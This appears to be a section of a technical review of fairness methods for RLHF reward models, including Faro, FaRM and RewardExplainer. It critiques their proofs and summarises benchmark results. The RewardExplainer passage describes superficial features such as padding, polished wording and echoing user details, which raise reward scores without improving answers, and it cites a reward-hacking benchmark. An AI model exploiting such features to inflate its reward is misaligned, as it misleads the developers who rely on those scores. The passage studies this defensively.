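The constraints use average probabilities instead of agreement rates because a tiny change in the weights usually changes no ranking, so agreement rates would give training no gradient to follow. The proof assumes that a small gap between groups in average probability guarantees an equally small gap in agreement rates, which isn't true in general. Suppose the model gives every choice by one group a probability of 0.6. For a second group, it gives 60% of choices a probability of 0.99 and the other 40% a probability of 0.01. The averages are 0.6 and 0.598, so the first constraint is almost satisfied. But the model agrees with all of the first group's choices and only 60% of the second's, a gap of 40 percentage points.

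### How these differ from the standard definitions

The constraints take their names from research on algorithms that make decisions about people, such as whether to grant a loan. In that research, demographic parity means approving the same share of each group, whether or not the applicants would repay. Faro's version averages the probability of the choices people made, so it measures how well the model predicts each group's choices, which is closer to equal agreement than to demographic parity.

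Equalized odds normally compares people with the same true outcome. For example, it requires a lender to approve the same share of each group among applicants who would repay, and likewise among those who wouldn't. In Faro, $Y$ records whether the model's own ranking was correct. The constraint therefore equalises the model's confidence across groups when it is right and when it is wrong, but doesn't limit how often it is wrong. If the model ranks 90% of one group's pairs correctly and 50% of another's, with an average $p$ of 0.8 on correct pairs and 0.3 on incorrect ones in both groups, it satisfies the constraint. The agreement disparity is again 40 points.

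Under the 2017 definition by Kusner and others, a model is counterfactually fair if its prediction for a person would be the same had that person belonged to a different group. Faro instead compares different people who share an unrestricted attribute. Suppose a model gives women's choices an average probability of 80% on cooking questions and 60% on engineering questions, and the reverse for men of the same age. If each group asks about the two topics equally often, both average 70% and Faro's constraint holds. But when a woman and a man ask the same question, the model's probabilities for their choices differ by 20 points on average.

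Of the three constraints, demographic parity is therefore the most relevant to the agreement disparity, although it controls the disparity only loosely.

### The training loop, the anchor group and the guarantee

Faro enforces its limits with a Lagrangian, which turns each constraint into a penalty of adjustable strength:

$$\min_{\phi}\,\max_{\nu \ge 0}\; L(\phi) + \sum_j \nu_j\, C_j(\phi)$$

Here $\phi$ stands for the reward model's weights, $L$ is the Bradley-Terry loss, $C_j$ is how far a gap exceeds its limit, and $\nu_j$ is the strength of the penalty. All penalties start at zero, so the first round is ordinary training. The algorithm then measures the gaps, strengthens the penalty for those above their limits, weakens it for those within their limits, and trains again. Finally, it averages the weights from all rounds.

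For example, with a limit of 2 points and a step size of 10, a gap of 8 points raises the penalty from 0 to 10 × 0.06 = 0.6. If the next round leaves a gap of 5 points, the penalty rises to 0.9. If the gap then falls to 1 point, the penalty drops to 0.8. Developers choose the gap they will tolerate, and the algorithm finds the penalty needed to reach it. With FaRM, they have to guess a value of $\lambda$ and see what gap it leaves.

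Comparing every pair of groups takes much more computation as the number of groups grows. Ten groups make 45 pairs, and combining characteristics creates more groups. For example, three genders and three employment statuses give nine. Faro instead compares each group with a single anchor group, so ten groups need nine comparisons. If every group is within 2 points of the anchor, any two groups are within 4 points of each other. Developers can also set a tighter limit for a group that needs more protection.

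The paper proves a guarantee for this procedure. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the gaps exceed their limits by no more than

$$\rho + c_1 R\,T^{-1/2} + c_2\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/n}$$

The quantity $\rho$ is the error left when each round stops training early, $R$ is the maximum penalty, and $T$ is the number of rounds. The paper doesn't specify the factors $c_1$ and $c_2$. More computing power reduces the first two terms, but only more data can reduce the third, which depends on $n$, the number of pairs from the smallest group. With $c_2 = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the third term is 5.5 points for 1,000 pairs and 17 points for 100. The guarantee is therefore weakest when one group is small, and that group is often the one developers worry about most.

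The proof also assumes that averaging the weights of several models gives a model at least as good as those models are on average. This holds for convex problems, where the loss is bowl-shaped, but not for neural networks in general. The formula is a reasonable guide to what limits fairness, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular reward model is fair.

### Whether a fair reward produces a fair policy

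*Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* also claims to prove that a policy trained with a Faro reward model is at least as fair, up to a small error, as one trained with an ordinary reward model. The proof assumes that both policies start from the same reference model and use the same KL penalty.

The proof relies on the fact that a larger reward gap between two answers leads to a larger gap in their probabilities under the policy. From this it concludes that shrinking the difference in reward between groups must also shrink the difference between them in the policy. This step fails because the difference in the policy also depends on how likely the reference model was to write each group's preferred answer.

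Suppose the reference model writes one group's preferred answer 50% of the time and the other group's 10% of the time, and that $\beta = 1$ in the exact solution for the policy. A perfectly equal reward model scores each group's preferred answer ln 3 higher than the alternative, predicting both groups' choices with 75% probability. This triples the odds that the policy writes each group's preferred answer, so the first group gets its answer 75% of the time and the second only 25%. If the reward model instead gives the second group's answer a lead of ln 27, it predicts that group's choices with 96% probability, and the policy writes each group's preferred answer 75% of the time. The unequal reward model makes the policy equal by offsetting the reference model's bias.

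A second result bounds how much training can worsen the policy's fairness. The difference between groups grows by at most $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$. This bound becomes uninformative at a KL divergence of only 0.5, where it allows an increase of 100 percentage points.

Repairing the reward model is still useful, because a biased reward can push a policy towards one group's preferences. But developers also need to measure the trained policy, since it can still produce unequal results when the reward is equal across groups.

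### Tests on stereotypes, toxicity and census data

Faro's developers trained reward models on PRISM, starting from small versions of Gemma 2, Phi-3 and Qwen2.5. They tested the models on BBQ, which Elle also used. The table covers BBQ's ambiguous questions. On these, a bias score of 0 means wrong answers follow stereotypes as often as they contradict them.

| Model and measure | Original | Demographic parity | Equalized odds | Counterfactual fairness |
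|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, bias | 14.73 | 6.81 | 12.96 | 10.55 |
| Gemma, accuracy | 63.9% | 63.2% | 63.7% | 62.9% |
| Phi-3, bias | 11.91 | 9.15 | 10.86 | 9.01 |
| Phi-3, accuracy | 42.1% | 46.6% | 44.0% | 45.9% |
| Qwen, bias | 11.44 | 9.11 | 10.87 | 8.04 |
| Qwen, accuracy | 59.0% | 59.2% | 57.7% | 58.9% |

The demographic parity constraint more than halved Gemma's bias and lowered its accuracy by 0.7 points. By BBQ's usual formula, the share of Gemma's wrong answers that followed a stereotype fell from about 70% to about 59%. The other two models improved less.

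However, the "original" column describes the language model before any training on PRISM. The Faro models differ from it both in having learned from PRISM's raters and in having a constraint. The table doesn't include a reward model trained on PRISM without the constraint, which would have separated the two effects. The differences between the three versions of Faro suggest that the choice of constraint matters, but they don't show how much any version improves on ordinary training.

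The developers also tested toxicity. For each prompt, they drew ten answers, used a reward model to pick the best, and used a separate classifier to measure the ratio of the selected answer's toxicity to an unselected answer's. A ratio below 1 means that selection reduced toxicity. For Gemma, the ratio was 0.71 with the original reward model and between 0.19 and 0.46 with Faro. For Phi-3 and Qwen, Faro lowered the ratio by at most 0.08.

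Neither benchmark measures agreement with real groups of people. PRISM contains the choices needed to measure this, but the paper gives no group's agreement rate before or after the repair. It reports only how much the constraint violations fell (0.55, 0.44 and 0.41 for the three versions of Gemma), not their starting values. If these are absolute reductions, the largest gap must have started at 55 points or more, far above the disparities Li and colleagues measured on PRISM. If they are proportional, the gaps roughly halved.

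The clearest evidence that Faro reduces the gaps it targets comes from a test without language models, predicting employment from US census data. Each version had the smallest gap on its own fairness measure. The demographic parity version reduced its gap from 3.7 to 0.7 points while accuracy rose slightly, from 87.7% to 88.9%. Its equalized odds gap barely changed, from 11.2 to 11.1 points, so meeting one definition of fairness didn't bring the model closer to meeting the other.

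### Equal scores, equal agreement and a better worst group

FaRM aims for equal scores, Faro's first constraint for roughly equal agreement, and MaxMin-RLHF for the best possible result for the worst-off group. These goals can require different reward models even in a very small case.

Imagine a majority that supplies 80% of the choices, a minority that supplies the rest, and only two prompts. The first is from someone coping with a loss. One answer is secular and the other draws on faith, and 90% of the majority and 60% of the minority choose the secular one. The second prompt asks about a tax form, and 70% of the majority but only 30% of the minority choose the short answer over the detailed one. If a coin toss settles ties, the goals lead to these results:

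| Goal | Ranked first on loss | Ranked first on tax | Majority's agreement rate | Minority's agreement rate | Disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | Secular | Short | 80% | 45% | 35 points |
| Equal scores for the secular and faith-based answers | Tie | Short | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| Equal agreement | Tie | Tie | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| Best result for the worst-served group | Secular | Detailed | 60% | 65% | 5 points |

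Equalising the scores of the secular and faith-based answers shrinks the disparity but makes the model worse for both groups, because most of the minority also preferred the secular answer. Only a model that scores all answers alike, and is therefore useless, has zero disparity. The model with the highest agreement for the worst-served group raises the minority's agreement by 20 points compared with pooled training and lowers the majority's by 20. A rule requiring exactly equal agreement would reject this model in favour of the useless one, whereas a rule allowing a gap of up to 5 points would accept it.

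In the example, overall agreement falls from 73% under pooled training to 61% for the model that serves the minority best. Some loss of accuracy on the pooled choices is unavoidable when groups want different things, so it doesn't prove that a repair is bad. FaRM's losses are harder to justify because they include 8.4 points on reasoning for the Llama model, and people from different groups seldom disagree about which solution to a mathematics problem is correct.

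The goals can also conflict in real data. In *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) adapted four language models to 13 groups of Americans, defined by politics, gender, marital status, education or income. They trained a separate version of each model on each group's most common answers to opinion surveys, using the same number of training pairs for every group within a characteristic. After direct preference optimisation, the models matched every group's opinions better, but the gap between the best- and worst-matched groups widened for all five characteristics. The widening was statistically clear only for politics, gender and marital status.

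The politics gap roughly doubled because the models already matched Democrats better and then improved more for them than for Republicans. The models at first matched men slightly better than women, but the match for women improved about three times as much and ended up higher. This training failed on every characteristic when judged by agreement disparity, but succeeded on every one when judged by the worst-served group's result. The experiment adapted language models to one group at a time, so it didn't test whether a shared reward model would behave the same way.

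*TPO* (2026) points out that a worst-group objective treats each group's data as fixed, although the questions a group asks and its members' preferences may change after training. A model that protects the worst-off group in the training data might therefore fail the same group later. *TPO* proposes a hierarchical version of the objective that also guards against changes within groups.

### Retraining on rewritten answers

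FaRM and Faro both need developers to name the groups in advance. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead look for whatever features a reward model responds to, then retrain the model to rely on them less. They train a second language model, the explainer, to describe why one answer scored higher than another. To test an explanation, they add the feature it names to the lower-scoring answer and remove it from the higher-scoring one. If the lower score rises and the higher score falls, they treat the explanation as faithful and use it to train the explainer further.

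For one reward model, this process found six features that can raise a score without improving the answer, including padding, polished wording and repeating the user's details back to them. He and colleagues then took ordinary preference pairs and rewrote the rejected answer to include one of these features, leaving the chosen answer unchanged. They removed pairs where the rewrite might have made the rejected answer better, and fine-tuned the reward model on the rest with the usual Bradley-Terry loss.

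They tested three reward models on RewardHackBench, which checks whether superficial tricks can fool a reward model. As a control, they fine-tuned each model on the same amount of ordinary preference data:

| Reward model | Before | After ordinary data | After targeted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX (Llama 3) | 70.2% | 74.8% | 77.8% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2% | 76.2% | 78.7% |
| Skywork (Qwen3, 1.7B) | 76.9% | 77.6% | 78.0% |

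The targeted data helped most, but ordinary data alone produced 60% to 71% of the improvement. Scores on JudgeBench, a test of general judgement, changed little. One model gained 1.7 points, and the other two lost 1.3 and 0.4.

He and colleagues did not test whether the retraining changed gaps between demographic groups. The test would be easy to run, because Li and colleagues audited two of the same reward models, FsfairX and RM-Mistral-7B, and found disparities by location of 7.3 and 8.1 points. The retraining could narrow or widen such gaps. A reward model that relied less on polished wording might judge plainly written answers more fairly. But a language model helped decide which features were irrelevant to quality, and some groups may value a feature it classed as irrelevant, such as acknowledging the user's feelings.

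RewardExplainer adds a feature only to rejected answers, so applying it to signs of group identity would be risky. If the feature were a dialect, the reward model could learn to penalise it. The prefix-bias augmentation of Kumar and colleagues, by contrast, treats chosen and rejected answers alike.

### Repairs outside the reward model

Other researchers use reward models for fairness without trying to equalise agreement. *BiasGRPO* (2026) trains one to score how biased a sentence is, using language models' picks of the most and least biased sentence in each set. *Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models* (2025) uses a reward model to give more weight to fair lines of reasoning when a language model makes a decision. In a test on online comments that mention religion, the equalized odds gap fell by more than 10 points from a starting value above 60. Both methods could make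 outputs less prejudiced, but neither was meant to help a reward model predict neglected raters' choices.

*A Scalable Multi Task Learning Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements* (2026) presents a method that preserves group differences when predicting how people label toxic text, based on both who is judging and whom the text is about. The version that also kept disagreements within each group did best, and a comparison method that used only whom the text was about did substantially worse. The method was built for labelling, so it would need changes before it could score answers for a policy.

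Developers can also leave the reward model alone and correct for its bias while training the policy. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, by researchers mostly at Meta, does this with about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in race or gender. The researchers labelled each pair by whether the difference should affect the answer, and applied the correction only where it shouldn't.

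The most successful version compares both sets of answers under the same prompt. Suppose the policy answers the same question from a woman and from a man. The researchers change the gendered words in the answers written for the man and score them as if the woman had received them. If her own answers average 5.0 and the adapted ones 4.2, the 0.8 gap must come from the answers, since the prompt is identical. Training then adjusts the rewards to shrink this gap, and does the same under the man's prompt. This is much closer to the standard meaning of counterfactual fairness than Faro's constraint is, because only the person's gender changes.

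The researchers started from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model fine-tuned on conversations that never mentioned people. This model treated the groups alike but was unhelpful. Ordinary GRPO training made it more helpful but also made its answers differ more by race and gender. The corrected version became about as helpful, and language models acting as judges rated its answers as more consistent in substance, tone and assumptions about ability. But every correction the researchers tried only slowed the growth of bias. Because the judges were all language models, the experiment doesn't show whether people from the groups concerned would prefer the corrected answers. The researchers plan to work next on reward models that ignore irrelevant demographic cues.
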